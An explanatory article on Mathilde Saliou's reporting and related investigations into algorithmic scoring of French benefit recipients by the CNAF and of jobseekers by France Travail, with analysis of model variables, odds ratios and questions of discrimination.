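# Mathilde Saliou's reporting on algorithmic discrimination in French public administration

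## Who Mathilde Saliou is and what she covers

Mathilde Saliou is a French journalist who writes about the effects of digital technology on society for the technology news site Next (formerly Next INpact). Her coverage includes the software that French public bodies use to calculate benefits, match records and select people for checks, and how it can leave some groups worse off than others. Soizic Pénicaud, who co-founded a volunteer group that keeps an inventory of public algorithms, told a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026 that administrations have used programs to calculate benefits and taxes for sixty years. According to Pénicaud's account in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026), the subject was hardly part of public debate when she took it up around 2017. It drew more attention with the 2018 launch of Parcoursup, the platform that allocates places in higher education,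 and later with the scoring of benefit recipients by the national family-benefits fund (CNAF).

Saliou is a graduate of Sciences Po Paris. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, made her an Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellow in 2023 and has published four articles under her byline, one of them co-written. Its author page for her, *Mathilde Saliou*, lists The Guardian, Radio France Internationale, 20 Minutes and Les Inrocks among her past employers. Journalismfund Europe's *Mathilde Saliou* also lists Slate France and the broadcaster Arte. In a note about herself for *Tapping around the blackbox* (2024), a session at Dataharvest, a conference of investigative journalists, she writes that she studies "the effects of technology on society" and how society shapes innovation.

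The Paris publisher Grasset published Saliou's book, *Technoféminisme*, in February 2023. Its subtitle, *Comment le numérique aggrave les inégalités* (how digital technology makes inequalities worse), states its thesis. The arts association Constant summarised the argument in *Technofeminism*, its announcement of a talk she gave on the book. According to that summary, the web has given women, people of colour and LGBTQIA+ people somewhere to speak and meet, but they still face discrimination and violence there, as they do offline. It adds that the algorithms behind online platforms and "certain administrative decisions" carry biases against them. Although this wording is Constant's, it places public administration within the book's argument.

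Saliou's own voice comes through more in her slides for *Comment rendre le numérique plus inclusif*, a talk to the French free-software association April on 16 March 2024. They say that getting out of the "dystopie" requires people to "casser quelques mythes" (break a few myths), and ask whether digital technology is objective, impartial and neutral. She challenges its objectivity with the programmers' saying "Garbage in, garbage out" and Joy Buolamwini's 2018 *Gender Shades*, which found that commercial face-analysis programs misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. She challenges its impartiality with research on women in open-source development, a field with few women. Her remedies range from training for individuals to "le politique" (politics) for society as a whole.

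None of those examples comes from a public office, and what they show may not hold for public administration. Buolamwini found that the programs were wrong more often about one group. Critics of a tool that selects benefit files usually object that it sends more checks to one group, which could happen even if its predictions were equally accurate for everyone. Someone who considers unequal accuracy a fault may still defend unequal checking as efficient. Saliou's general case against the neutrality of technology is therefore a reason to examine administrative software, but each system has to be examined separately.

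### Trans people and the welfare database

In *For Trans People, Online Transitioning Can Be a Nightmare*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Saliou interviewed Eliott, a trans man; Violet, who transitioned in 2022; and Daisy Letourneur, a trans woman and member of the feminist association Toutes des femmes, which campaigns for people to be free to change their recorded name and gender. Since 2016, people in France have been able to change their first name at the town hall, and officials may no longer demand medical evidence of a transition. A full change of civil status still requires a legal process, with testimonials from friends and family.

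Eliott applied in June 2020 and had his answer in January 2021. Updating his birth certificate then took a week. Changing his social security number was harder. In France, the first digit is 1 for men and 2 for women, and the number identifies the person's file, so a trans person who corrects the recorded sex gets a new number and a new, empty account. Eliott waited two to three months for his, and the administration closed the old account two weeks before it processed the new one. "I lost all my medical history," he told Saliou. He also lost his sick-leave documents and the record of past payments.

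This can happen without anyone intending harm. Whoever designed the number assumed that sex never changes. That causes no problems for most people, but the few whose sex does change lose everything that depends on the number.

The other failures the article describes come from information being stored in several places. The welfare office began to address Eliott as "mister" but kept his former name, and asked him for documents he had already sent. His bank issued a card with the right name but the title "madam". After Violet moved to another region, it took her months of calls to find out that her change of identity was on record at her old welfare office but not at the new one. Some of her benefits stopped for two months. FranceConnect, the state's single login for public services, did not help either, since she first had to change her name by hand on every administrative site. Letourneur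 thought she had finished with all this until, years later, her deadname, the name she used before transitioning, appeared in a database at her child's school.

Saliou reports the testimony of only three people here, two of whom know each other, since Violet had turned to Eliott for help. The article has no reply from a welfare office and no estimate of how many people lose payments this way. It is good evidence that such failures occur and of how they happen, but weak evidence of how common they are. Its picture of the state is not uniformly bad, since Letourneur finds private companies more "erratic" than public servants, who at least "know what an official paper looks like".

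The interviews support Saliou's claim that "Flawed data architecture only increases the difficulties" that trans people face. They only partly support her claim that "Algorithmic mismanagement at the administration level" can lead to mistaken diagnoses and the denial of welfare. Violet went two months without some of her benefits. Eliott's missing medical history might lead to a wrong diagnosis, but nobody in the article received one. Saliou also mentions that the administration uses automated systems to detect fraud, but none of the three interviewees says that such a system flagged them. Violet attributes her trouble to an office that did not have her new details.

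### Interviews, and other people's investigations

*Fighting in the Dark*, which Saliou wrote with Nicolas Kayser-Bril and Naiara Bellio of AlgorithmWatch around the start of 2024, also draws mainly on interviews. It follows people who challenged automated systems. A Polish harm-reduction charity sued Facebook for removing pages that gave information about drugs. Anastasia Dedyukhina complained in 2021 about illegal face recognition at a Barcelona trade fair, and the Spanish data-protection authority fined the organisers €200,000 two years later. A French engineer spent years warning the authorities that recruitment software could share blocklists of applicants, but received only an acknowledgement of receipt.

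The passage on the French family-benefits algorithm combines other people's findings with the reporters' own work. Pénicaud and several associations obtained details of the algorithm through freedom-of-information requests, and the article relays what statistical analyses then showed. The reporters add accounts from benefit recipients. People have a legal right to ask how an algorithm has treated them, but several recipients said they would not use that right, for fear of triggering a check on themselves. The people who handle such requests also oversee the payments. This reporting is useful because it suggests why so few individual cases come to light.

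The same passage is less careful elsewhere. It quotes nobody from the benefits fund, and it says the disclosure "proved that welfare controls were discriminatory". Discrimination is a legal conclusion as well as a statistical one, and the associations that reached it still had to argue it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The passage is also not Saliou's alone, since she shares the byline with two others.

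Her recent work for Next includes *Clément Le Ludec* (2026), an interview with the sociologist of that name, published on 2 October 2026, the day his book appeared. Le Ludec studied workers in Madagascar who label data for French AI companies, and talked to the founders of French start-ups. Saliou introduces the book and asks the questions, while the findings and opinions are Le Ludec's. He had started in 2018 with a survey of people in France who do small online tasks for pay. Many respondents lived on the *revenu de solidarité active* (RSA), the French minimum income, and he says that 50 euros a month from such tasks was more than a top-up for them. Saliou's two remaining articles for AlgorithmWatch are less closely related to public administration. One is about musicians who adapt to streaming platforms, and the other is about navigation apps that send traffic through small towns.

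### Benefits, checks and what counts as discrimination

Local family-benefits funds, the *caisses d'allocations familiales* (CAF), pay French households the RSA, as well as family allowances, housing benefit, an allowance for disabled adults and a supplement for people on low wages. How much a household gets depends on facts that change, such as its income, its rent and who lives at the address, and recipients report much of this information themselves. Some of it is therefore wrong at any given moment. According to an explanatory note by the CAF, the checks are meant to detect and correct these errors.

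An overpayment (*indu*) is any money a recipient gets beyond what was due, whatever the reason. If someone on the RSA forgets to declare 50 euros earned from online tasks and the CAF pays too much as a result, that is an overpayment. It is also an overpayment if the CAF pays too much because a clerk mistyped the rent. Fraud requires intent, such as deliberately hiding the same 50 euros. The government makes this distinction in a written answer to a deputy, published by the Assemblée nationale, when it refers to errors that do or do not amount to fraud.

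The CAF (2026) explains that some checks begin when the computer system or a case handler detects an inconsistency in a file, or when a report comes from outside. Others begin with a risk score, which estimates how likely a file is to contain a large overpayment. Similarly, a car insurer charges a young driver more because other young drivers have had accidents, however well this one drives. The score is based on resemblance and doesn't measure intent, so a file with a high score may be in perfect order. Critics still call it a "suspicion score" because the person behind the file has to answer the questions.

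Whether such a score discriminates depends on which of two legal definitions is used. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic the law protects, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. For example, a company that pays a bonus only to full-time staff may be discriminating indirectly if most of its part-timers are women. Much of the dispute will then be about whether the company had a good reason for the rule and no less harmful way of achieving its aim.

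Scoring tools are prone to indirect discrimination because they can use proxy variables, which are permitted facts that correlate with protected ones. Single parenthood is an example, since most single parents are women. In *Profilage et discriminations*, a written question to the government about the CAF, the deputy Louis Boyard raised criteria that are neutral "en apparence". The court filing that Amnesty International (2024) published in English alleges direct and indirect discrimination separately. The problem with Eliott's social security number also looks more like indirect discrimination. The same rule sets everyone's first digit, but only people who change their recorded sex lose an account because of it. A stable identifier is a legitimate aim, but it is harder to see why it required closing the old account before the new one was ready.

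### Calculating, ranking and deciding

In a benefits office, "algorithm" can refer to programs that do very different jobs, and people often direct complaints about one at another. A program that calculates an entitlement applies existing legal rules to a household's income, rent and children to determine how much it is due. The calculation has a right answer, which a person could work out on paper. If the program treats a group unfairly, the cause is the rules, a mistake in coding them, or the records it uses.

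A program that ranks people for checks has no such rule to apply. It estimates which current cases resemble past ones. Pénicaud classed the CNAF's targeting tool as predictive, along with Signaux faibles, which the economy ministry uses to spot companies that may be heading for bankruptcy so that it can help them. The two tools use the same general kind of technique with nearly opposite consequences, so the complaint can hardly be about prediction alone. What the office does to those at the top of the list also matters. And since no law specifies what anyone's score should be, a recipient cannot show that it is wrong in the way they could show that a housing benefit is 40 euros short.

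A decision is fully automated when the software's output takes effect without anyone reviewing it first. This depends on how the office works as well as on the program. A calculator whose result directly sends or stops a payment would only be assisting if a clerk had to approve the figure. French law gives people rights even when a decision is only partly automated. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, the deputy Paula Forteza reminded the government that a 2016 law requires an administration to tell people explicitly whenever an algorithm has "contributed" to an individual decision about them.

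*Fighting in the Dark* does not distinguish ranking from deciding when it says that the family-benefits algorithm leads in many cases to "the automated suspension of benefits". The CAF describe their score as a decision aid that controllers use to choose files, which would make it a ranking tool, with a person reviewing the file before any payment changes. How much that person's judgement counts is open to question. The deputy whom the government was answering on errors and fraud had claimed that a very high score almost obliges controllers to find an irregularity. If he is right, the tool comes closer to deciding than the CAF's description suggests.

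## What the code of the family-benefits algorithm shows

In *Fighting in the Dark*, Saliou and her co-authors relayed analyses of the CNAF's source code. Such code is good evidence of how much each fact about a household raises or lowers its score. It is weaker evidence of whom the CAF end up checking, which the argument about discrimination largely depends on.

### How the code became public

France Info published an investigation of the scoring on 9 December 2022. A deputy then asked the government for the code in understandable language and a complete list of its variables. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the government answered in October 2023 that it had obtained the algorithm's main characteristics.

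In December 2022, La Quadrature du Net (2022), a French digital-rights association, asked the CNAF for the statistical tables for every model since the scoring began. It also asked how long the CNAF kept each score, how often it updated the scores, and which companies or public bodies had helped build the system. The association published its analysis of the code on 27 November 2023, and Le Monde and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports followed in early December.

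By then the code was out of date. The CAF had been using a newer model, built in 2018, since the end of 2019. La Quadrature du Net (2026) still did not have that model's variables in February 2026. A memo by the trade union CGT Finances quotes the argument that disclosing the criteria would let fraudsters put together files to get round them.

The CNAF nevertheless put the source code of its next model online in January 2026 and announced it in a press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). La Quadrature du Net pointed out that five days later, the fund was still defending secrecy in a brief to the Conseil d'État. This position is hard to follow because, if fraudsters can exploit the criteria, they have more to gain from those of a model in use than from those of a retired one.

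### How the older model produced a score

In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy summarised the model that La Quadrature du Net had analysed. Each variable has a coefficient between -0.81 and +0.89. The program adds up the coefficients that apply to a household and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, with 1 as the highest risk. The deputy called this a risk of fraud, but the CNAF's 2018 and 2026 models, at least, predict large overpayments whatever their cause.

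This description matches logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The CNAF says its 2026 model uses this method. Logistic regression usually converts a total *z* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(-*z*)). A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the total increases.

In an invented example, a file starts with a 10% risk, or odds of one to nine. A characteristic with the highest coefficient, +0.89, multiplies those odds by about 2.4 and raises the risk to about 21%. One with the lowest coefficient, -0.81, reduces it to about 5%. Because adding coefficients multiplies the odds, two characteristics at +0.89 would raise the same file's risk to about 40%. A household can therefore reach a high score through several ordinary circumstances that would not attract much attention individually.

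In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, deputies of the Écologiste et social group relayed a list of characteristics that expose people to checks. These include having a dependent child of 19 or over, having several changes of rent within a year, receiving the allowance for disabled adults, and being a single mother. The English summary on La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* page adds being poor, receiving minimum benefits, being unemployed and living in an underprivileged neighbourhood.

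Some of these variables have an obvious link to mistakes. Housing benefit depends on the rent, for instance, and tenants can forget to report a change in rent. A similar explanation for the neighbourhood is hard to find. La Quadrature du Net also writes that the algorithm "deliberately targets the most precarious". The coefficients can show that poor households score higher, but showing that this was deliberate would require knowing what the designers discussed.

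*Une mère isolée et précaire fragilisée par un contrôle ciblé*, published in Le Monde on 5 December 2023, describes one person's experience of a check. At the end of January 2023, the CAF of the Var, in the south of France, wrote to a single mother, whom the newspaper calls Juliette, to tell her that an inspector would visit her home to verify her file. Le Monde found that several elements of her situation made her "une suspecte idéale" (an ideal suspect) for the algorithm, which she had no means of knowing. The data used to calculate the scores included household income, family situation and the number of times a recipient logged in to the CAF website.

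Inspectors choose from a ranked list, but they also use other information and plan their rounds to save travel. A high score makes a visit more likely, but her profile alone is not enough to establish why the inspector visited her.

### The 2026 model

The CNAF explains how it built the current model, the DMDE ("datamining données entrantes"), in its technical note *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026). Every year the CAF check about 6,000 files chosen at random. The CNAF took two years of these, 12,000 files covering October 2021 to March 2023, and looked for characteristics associated with an overpayment of at least 600 euros lasting at least six months. It found such an overpayment in 18% of the files.

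Random selection is a safeguard because the results of earlier targeted checks would have overrepresented the people whom the CAF already suspected. The CNAF has also frozen the model for several years, so new checks do not feed back into the scores. But some groups may really have more large overpayments because the rules that apply to them are harder to follow. Neither measure corrects for this, since even a perfect sample would reproduce the difference.

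The model has two parts because the system for declaring income was reformed. Since March 2025, and since October 2024 in five départements, the CAF have pre-filled the quarterly income declarations for the RSA and the in-work supplement (*prime d'activité*) with data from employers and social-protection bodies, which should prevent many mistakes. One part of the model, with 17 variables, covers the months before the reform, and the other, with 11, covers the months after it. The final score is the average of the two parts' scores, weighted by the number of months each covers in the past two years. The pre-reform part will disappear in March 2027.

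The CNAF publishes an odds ratio for each characteristic. This is the factor by which the characteristic multiplies the odds of a large overpayment when the other variables are equal, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The table lists some of these ratios.

| Characteristic of the household | Odds ratio before the reform | Odds ratio after the reform | Share of such files with a large overpayment |
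|---|---|---|---|
| In-work supplement above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| All benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| RSA above €560 a month | 1.8 | not used | 37% |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement in 24 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 37% |
| A child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Repeated large downward corrections of pre-filled income | not used | 2.9 | 48% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
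| File managed by a guardian | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% |

The CNAF gives a reason for each factor. For example, a child over 19 may have started to earn, and counts as a dependant only while earning less than 55% of the minimum wage. Some family benefits also stop soon after that age. A guardian helps with the declarations, so errors are less common.

Before the reform, households that reported receiving maintenance from a former partner had an odds ratio of 1.9, and so did households that reported receiving none. Only those that had made no declaration about maintenance had a ratio of 1. The variable seems in practice to pick out people who have to file quarterly declarations, meaning those on the RSA or the in-work supplement, rather than single mothers.

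A hypothetical example shows how the parts combine. A worker receives 300 euros a month in in-work supplement and no other benefit, and the starting risk is 5% in both sub-models. Before the reform, three odds ratios apply: 2.7 for the supplement, 1.5 for total benefits between 200 and 1,400 euros, and 1.9 for the quarterly declaration. Together they multiply the odds by about 7.7 and raise the risk to 29%. After the reform, only the supplement (2.6) and the total (1.8) count, and the risk is 20%. A score calculated on 1 July 2026 would cover eight months before the reform and sixteen after it, so it would be (8 × 29 + 16 × 20) / 24, or 23%. It is above the starting 5% only because the worker receives the benefit.

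### What the CNAF took out

The CNAF kept a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain its link to overpayments. It excluded the recipient's sex because no rule depends on it. It excluded the address for a similar reason, which amounts to accepting the critics' point about neighbourhoods. It also excluded nationality, even though foreign nationals face special conditions that can lead to overpayments. Finally, it excluded any record of past checks or disputes, and data on behaviour, such as logins and phone calls, except for corrections to pre-filled income.

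The CNAF initially considered disability benefits admissible as variables, since the rules could explain a link, but later dropped them because they did not improve the prediction enough. The 2026 model therefore no longer has a variable for the disabled adults' allowance. Elsewhere in the same note, the fund writes that it discarded all variables corresponding to the 26 legally protected criteria "d'emblée" (from the outset), apart from those on economic situation. This is inconsistent with its account of the disability variables, which were still candidates at that stage, and with the age of children, which remains in the model.

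Single parenthood isn't a variable either. Single people, with or without a job, are the reference category, with an odds ratio of 1. Couples in which both partners work have a ratio of 0.8, and households with a partner who does not work have 1.3. A single mother may still score high because of the benefits she receives. The basic RSA for one person without other income is about 560 euros in the CNAF's table, so a larger payment usually means the recipient has a partner or children. That larger payment carries a ratio of 1.8 before the reform.

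Every version of the model takes economic situation into account. The CNAF acknowledges that several variables reflect it and that the model inherently targets low-income households more than better-off ones. It considers this unavoidable, since most of the benefits at risk of error depend on income. It adds that households with no income are checked less often than they would be under random selection, because they have less to declare wrongly. In the sample, 15% of households with no income had a large overpayment, against 26% of those with an income below 0.4 times the minimum wage. However, both groups have an odds ratio of 1 for income, so any difference in their scores must come from other variables.

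### How many checks depend on the score

The CAF pay benefits to 13.8 million households and calculate a score for all of them every month. In 2024 the score led to 166,000 checks. The CNAF stresses that this was less than 1% of the 31.5 million checks that year. However, 92% of that total were automatic corrections based on data exchanged with other bodies, such as the public employment service, which few recipients would think of as inspections. According to a later CNAF press kit, the total number of checks fell to 29.2 million in 2025.

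Home visits are a better measure of what people like Juliette go through. Le Monde reported in 2023 that the score triggered nearly 70% of them. The CNAF writes that in 2024 it triggered 46% of 91,000 on-site checks, or about 42,000. But the CNAF also writes that a third of the 166,000 checks triggered by the score took place on site, which would be about 55,000, so its figures do not quite match. On either figure, the score triggered a large share of the most intrusive checks. Of all the checks it triggered, on site or on paper, 7% ended in a finding of fraud.

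That part may well grow. The fund expects pre-filled declarations to make many other checks unnecessary, and plans to move some of the freed staff to score-led checks. It is also lengthening the minimum interval between two score-led checks from 12 or 18 months to 24. This would spare people repeated visits and send inspectors to people lower on the list.

### Is it bias if the errors are real?

The CNAF defends the model by saying that it finds costly errors, and that these are more common where benefits are complicated. Its best example is the in-work supplement, for which recipients declare many kinds of income and the CAF recalculate the entitlement every quarter. People often misunderstand what they should report. The CNAF also argues that, with some 700 inspectors for the whole country, it has to choose where to send them.

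The deputy Delphine Lingemann pointed out in *Développement des algorithmes de la caisse d'allocations familiales* that 31% of corrections after algorithm-led checks result in a payment to the household. These payments are a by-product, because the model predicts only overpayments. The CNAF justifies that choice with an estimate that 60% of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments.

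Critics answer that, whatever the reasons, the checks fall on the poor, on disabled people and on single mothers. Part of this follows from the definition of a large overpayment, regardless of the model's coefficients. The threshold is 600 euros over six months, or 100 euros a month, which is two-thirds of the entitlement of a household due 150 euros a month but only a fifteenth for one due 1,500. The CNAF acknowledges that larger benefits "mécaniquement" increase the chance of reaching the threshold. It can reply that more public money is at stake in those cases, but a threshold set as a percentage of the entitlement would have ranked households differently, and the choice between the two is more a matter of policy than of statistics.

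The odds ratios are also a poor guide to how often each group gets a high score, because they compare households that are alike in every other variable, and real groups are not. Among households with more than 560 euros of RSA, 37% had a large overpayment, against 15% of those without RSA. That gap alone gives an odds ratio of about 3.3, well above the published 1.8. Much of the difference between the two ratios probably comes from things that accompany the RSA, such as higher total benefits and changes in entitlement, and several of these also raise the score. The published ratio can also be the higher of the two. Students who tell the CAF that they are keeping their student accommodation over the summer have a pre-reform ratio of 1.8, yet they had large overpayments no more often than everyone else.

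Only results by group can show whom the tool selects, and even these can support either its critics or the CNAF. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 single parents and 100 of 1,000 couples have a large overpayment. A tool flags half of the overpaid files in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it selects 220 single parents and only 140 couples. A critic could point to the unequal number of checks. The CNAF could reply that 68% of the checks on single parents found an overpayment, against 36% for couples, which does not suggest that it checks single parents without cause. The real figures might favour either side, and it would also have to be shown that the error rates are equal.

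The CNAF examined which populations were over- or under-represented among the highest scores of the 2026 model. In its note, it concludes that the variables are justified and the method necessary and appropriate, but it gives no figures by group. This is the weakest part of an otherwise detailed document, because outsiders can check the coefficients but not their effects. In a statement published by ENAR, the European Network Against Racism, the coalition suing the CNAF describes an internal study from 2025 as having "recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects". That study may concern the model that the CAF have since retired.

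A member of the ethics committee that the fund set up in March 2025 asked for an analysis of the variable covering the work of the recipient and their partner. The CNAF concluded that the variable introduced no direct discrimination based on family configuration, but this does not address indirect discrimination against single-parent families. In the minutes of a November 2025 working group, the CNAF (2025) recorded the view that the fund is responsible for demonstrating that its models do not discriminate.

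The working group also considered how far inspectors follow the score. Under the 2018 model, 37% of files with a score of 0.9 or more went twelve months without a check, which the group took as a sign that decisions were not automatic. That seems right, but the other 63% were checked within a year. In 2024, there were about 12 score-led checks for every 1,000 households. The comparison is rough, since the 63% may include other kinds of check, but it suggests that a very high score makes a check much more likely, even though an inspector decides. The CNAF plans to track the share of files left unchecked, by score and by population, and each population's share of the checks made.

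## What internal documents show about other scoring tools

The CNAF eventually put its code online, but such openness is rare. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, Soizic Pénicaud's volunteer group told the parliamentary inquiry that administrations publish very little about the algorithms they buy, develop or use. Outsiders therefore often have to work from internal presentations that were leaked or released on request.

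On Madada, a website for freedom-of-information requests, someone asked about the algorithm in a pilot of new checks on jobseekers. One of the attachments, Madada's *Evolutions du contrôle de la recherche d'emploi* (2024), is a set of slides from a working group. Its agenda covers the context and aims of the reform, the trial phase, and questions. Slides like these help to date a reform and explain why the service wanted it. They are also good evidence of what managers want from a tool, which data they put into it and how far the project has got. They are poor evidence of what happens to people, since staff usually write them before the tool is in general use. They may also contain little about the tool's design, and they are no substitute for its code.

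*Fight against algorithmic social control*, La Quadrature du Net's campaign page, calls administrations' refusal to provide information "a sign of widespread embarrassment". Administrations may also refuse out of habit or for fear of helping cheats, so their refusal proves little about the tools.

The most detailed recent disclosures concern France Travail, the public employment service. They come from La Quadrature du Net, Radio France's investigative unit and the news site Mediapart rather than from Saliou, but they are a good test of her general argument that digital technology is not neutral.

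### Choosing which jobseekers to check

People who register with France Travail have to look for work, and the service checks whether they do. It carried out 200,000 checks in 2017 and 944,000 in 2025, and the target for 2027 is 1.5 million, according to *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour choisir les demandeurs d’emploi à contrôler* (Olcina, 2026). Specialised advisers do the checking. They weigh a "faisceau d'indices" (body of clues), including alerts from the adviser who normally supports the person, according to a document published by Vie publique, a government information site. Since a decree of 30 May 2025, the sanctions have ranged from partial suspension of the allowance to removal from the register.

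In December 2025, France Travail sent its ethics committee a plan to automate part of the selection of files for job-search checks, according to Martin (2026), in *France Travail*. La Quadrature du Net and Radio France revealed the internal document in July 2026. The project is called "Ciblage du contrôle de la recherche d'emploi" (targeting of job-search checks). A statistical model analyses "26 variables clés" (26 key variables) and classifies each file as "suspect" or "non suspect", and the suspect files get priority for a check. The model does not impose sanctions. France Travail wants to extend it to other groups of jobseekers and send the checking teams a targeted list every month.

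The figures in the coverage are not equally well supported. Olcina quotes the number of variables from the document itself. *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi* (Leclerc, 2026) and *France Travail veut utiliser une IA pour surveiller les chômeurs* (Bernard, 2026) both report that France Travail trained the model on about 60,000 past checks. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) reports the trial on 7,000 files. The figure of more than six million people is La Quadrature du Net's estimate of how many the model could assess each month if France Travail applied it to everyone on its register, including RSA recipients, who now have to register. Nobody has shown that France Travail already scores that many.

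The July articles also differed on whether the tool was in use. Olcina and Clubic called it an experiment, but according to Leclerc's headline, France Travail was already scoring every jobseeker. By October, La Quadrature du Net was describing it as the algorithm France Travail uses to select people for checks.

A trial on 7,000 files is large enough to estimate how often the model is right overall, but it may contain few people from any small group. If 2% of the files belonged to people with a particular disability, that would be 140 files, perhaps a dozen of them labelled "suspect". That is too few to tell whether the model treats these people differently. Even a small error rate would also matter on a national scale, since wrongly classing 1% of six million people as suspect would affect 60,000 of them.

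Olcina and Bernard together name about ten of the variables, including level of education, time on the register, recent interviews, use of the service's programmes, cancelled or postponed appointments, past breaches of obligations, and whether the person has a CV online. None of these is a legally protected characteristic, but several could be proxies for one. People with a chronic illness or young children probably cancel more appointments, and older jobseekers tend to stay unemployed longer.

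Without the model's coefficients, however, it is impossible to tell how much any of this matters, or even whether a variable raises or lowers suspicion. For example, one variable is whether someone is looking for work in an occupation with a shortage of applicants. This might raise suspicion, because the person should have found a job by now, or lower it, because they are looking where the jobs are. A table of odds ratios like the CNAF's would show which.

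Critics also cannot fill the gap with what they know about the CAF. When the service was still called Pôle emploi, deputies proposed an amendment on its checks. Their explanatory statement, published by the Assemblée nationale, lists criteria that make a check more likely. Apart from birth outside France, these closely resemble the criteria that critics found in the CAF's family-benefits score, but none of the listed criteria is among the variables that Olcina and Bernard name.

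### Learning from past checks

The CNAF trained its current model on randomly chosen files. A model trained on ordinary past checks can give skewed results because the files were not chosen at random, and someone often had a reason for picking them.

Suppose that 15% of jobseekers neglect their obligations, whether or not they have a CV online. Take 1,000 people without an online CV and 1,000 with one. Among those without a CV, advisers pick 100 people they already suspect, and 40 are in breach. Among those with a CV, the service checks 100 people at random and finds 15 in breach. A model that uses only the CV will estimate a risk of 40% for people without one and 15% for everyone else, so the next checks will go to people without a CV. Each group contains 150 people in breach, so the difference comes entirely from how the service chose whom to check.

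The estimates go wrong when something outside the model, such as an adviser's hunch, influences who gets checked and is also related to who is in breach. Checking one group more often is not enough to cause this. If the service had checked 500 people without a CV and 100 with one, choosing at random within each group, it would have found about 15% in breach in both groups.

Past choices about whom to check can also affect new scores through the variable on previous breaches. If every check has a 20% chance of ending in a recorded breach, a person checked three times has a 49% chance of having a record, compared with 20% for someone who behaves the same way but was checked once. If a record makes a "suspect" label more likely, people whom the service has often checked will face more checks. The effect will be weaker if many breaches, such as missed appointments, are recorded without a check.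 The CNAF avoided the problem by leaving past checks out of its model.

Random selection would correct the estimates in the CV example, since 100 random checks in each group would find about 15 breaches in both. According to a footnote in La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026), France Travail chooses some checks at random and others with an algorithm, and it also targets particular groups, such as performing-arts workers, cross-border workers and people in insecure work. (At the CAF, some checks begin with a request from the police (La Quadrature du Net, 2026).) How serious the objection is therefore depends largely on how many of the 60,000 training checks were random, and on whether the designers accounted for how the service chose the rest.

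A random sample would not correct any bias in checkers' judgements. A household's declared rent is either right or wrong, but deciding whether someone has looked hard enough for work is partly a matter of opinion. If checkers are stricter with people who write badly, they will find more breaches among them even in a random sample, and a model trained on the results will flag similar people. This makes France Travail's task harder than the CNAF's, however it chooses its training data.

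France Travail argues that the model brings about the "suppression des a priori" (removal of preconceptions) by choosing files on objective criteria. This argument has some merit, because a model gives identical files the same result, whereas hunches vary between advisers and are hard to examine afterwards. But if the model learned from checks that began with hunches, it may apply the same preconceptions more consistently, which would be an example of "garbage in, garbage out", a saying Saliou uses in her slides.

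The deputies who proposed the amendment preferred random checks, which they said preserve "l'égalité statistique" (statistical equality) between jobseekers. They called the choice of targeting criteria discriminatory by nature. That overstates the law, which allows some criteria of this kind if the service can justify them. Random checks would probably find fewer breaches for the same effort. But 1.5 million checks a year would be about one for every four people on the register, so even random selection would give everyone a real prospect of a check.

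Socialist deputies also proposed a similar amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, to make the program for checking jobseekers openly accessible and documented. This would have helped whichever side was right about targeting to support its case.

### Artificial intelligence that reads the file

On 23 October 2026, La Quadrature du Net published another internal document, which France Travail's managers had presented to the ethics committee on 30 June. It concerns a generative AI tool, similar to ChatGPT, for the teams that carry out the checks. The stated aims include introducing continuous checking ("mettre en place le contrôle continu") and making checks systematic ("systématisation des contrôles").

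In the first stage, the tool will analyse the files of people whom the targeting model or another method has already selected for a check. This analysis will cover each person's administrative, professional and personal situation and the reports of their interviews. The tool will then produce a summary with "points d'attention" (points to note) to help prepare the conclusions of the check. It will not start checks or contact jobseekers. Bernard adds that the document mentions monitoring the 15 hours of weekly activity that the law on full employment requires of people on the register.

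France Travail told Mediapart that the tools would improve support for people seeking work and that any sanctions would still be based on "l'examen individuel de leur situation par un conseiller" (an adviser's individual examination of their situation). La Quadrature du Net expects the checkers to do little more than approve sanctions. The document supports France Travail's statement that a person will remain involved, but it can't show how carefully that person will read the file.

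The staffing plan gives some reason for concern. France Travail expects the time the tool saves to help it reach 1.5 million checks in 2027 "à effectifs constants" (with no increase in staff). La Quadrature du Net calculates that this is 400,000 more than in 2026, or 36%. With the same number of working hours, the average time per check would have to fall by about 27%. Unless the tool saves at least that much time on paperwork, advisers will have to spend less time per case on the examination that France Travail promises.

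A summary can also mislead by omission. It might list three missed appointments but leave out a note that the person was in hospital. An adviser who reads only the summary has no reason to look for the note. Bernard raises the related problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendations without questioning them enough.

Testing such a tool for discrimination requires a different method from the one that worked for the CAF, because a generative model has no short table of coefficients to publish. Testers could instead give it pairs of files that differ only in one detail, such as the person's sex or a foreign-sounding name, and compare the points it flags. They would need many pairs, because the tool can word its summary of the same file differently each time.

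The later stages are less certain. La Quadrature du Net writes that France Travail intends to automate the whole process by 2030, from selecting people to carrying out the checks. It argues that the tool could choose people and question them by email or text message if it were given new instructions and access to everyone's data. The document's phrase about making checks systematic is compatible with that reading, but the technical steps are the association's own projection. If France Travail checked everyone, the concern would shift from unequal selection to whether the tool reads everyone's file equally well.

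### Tools meant to help jobseekers

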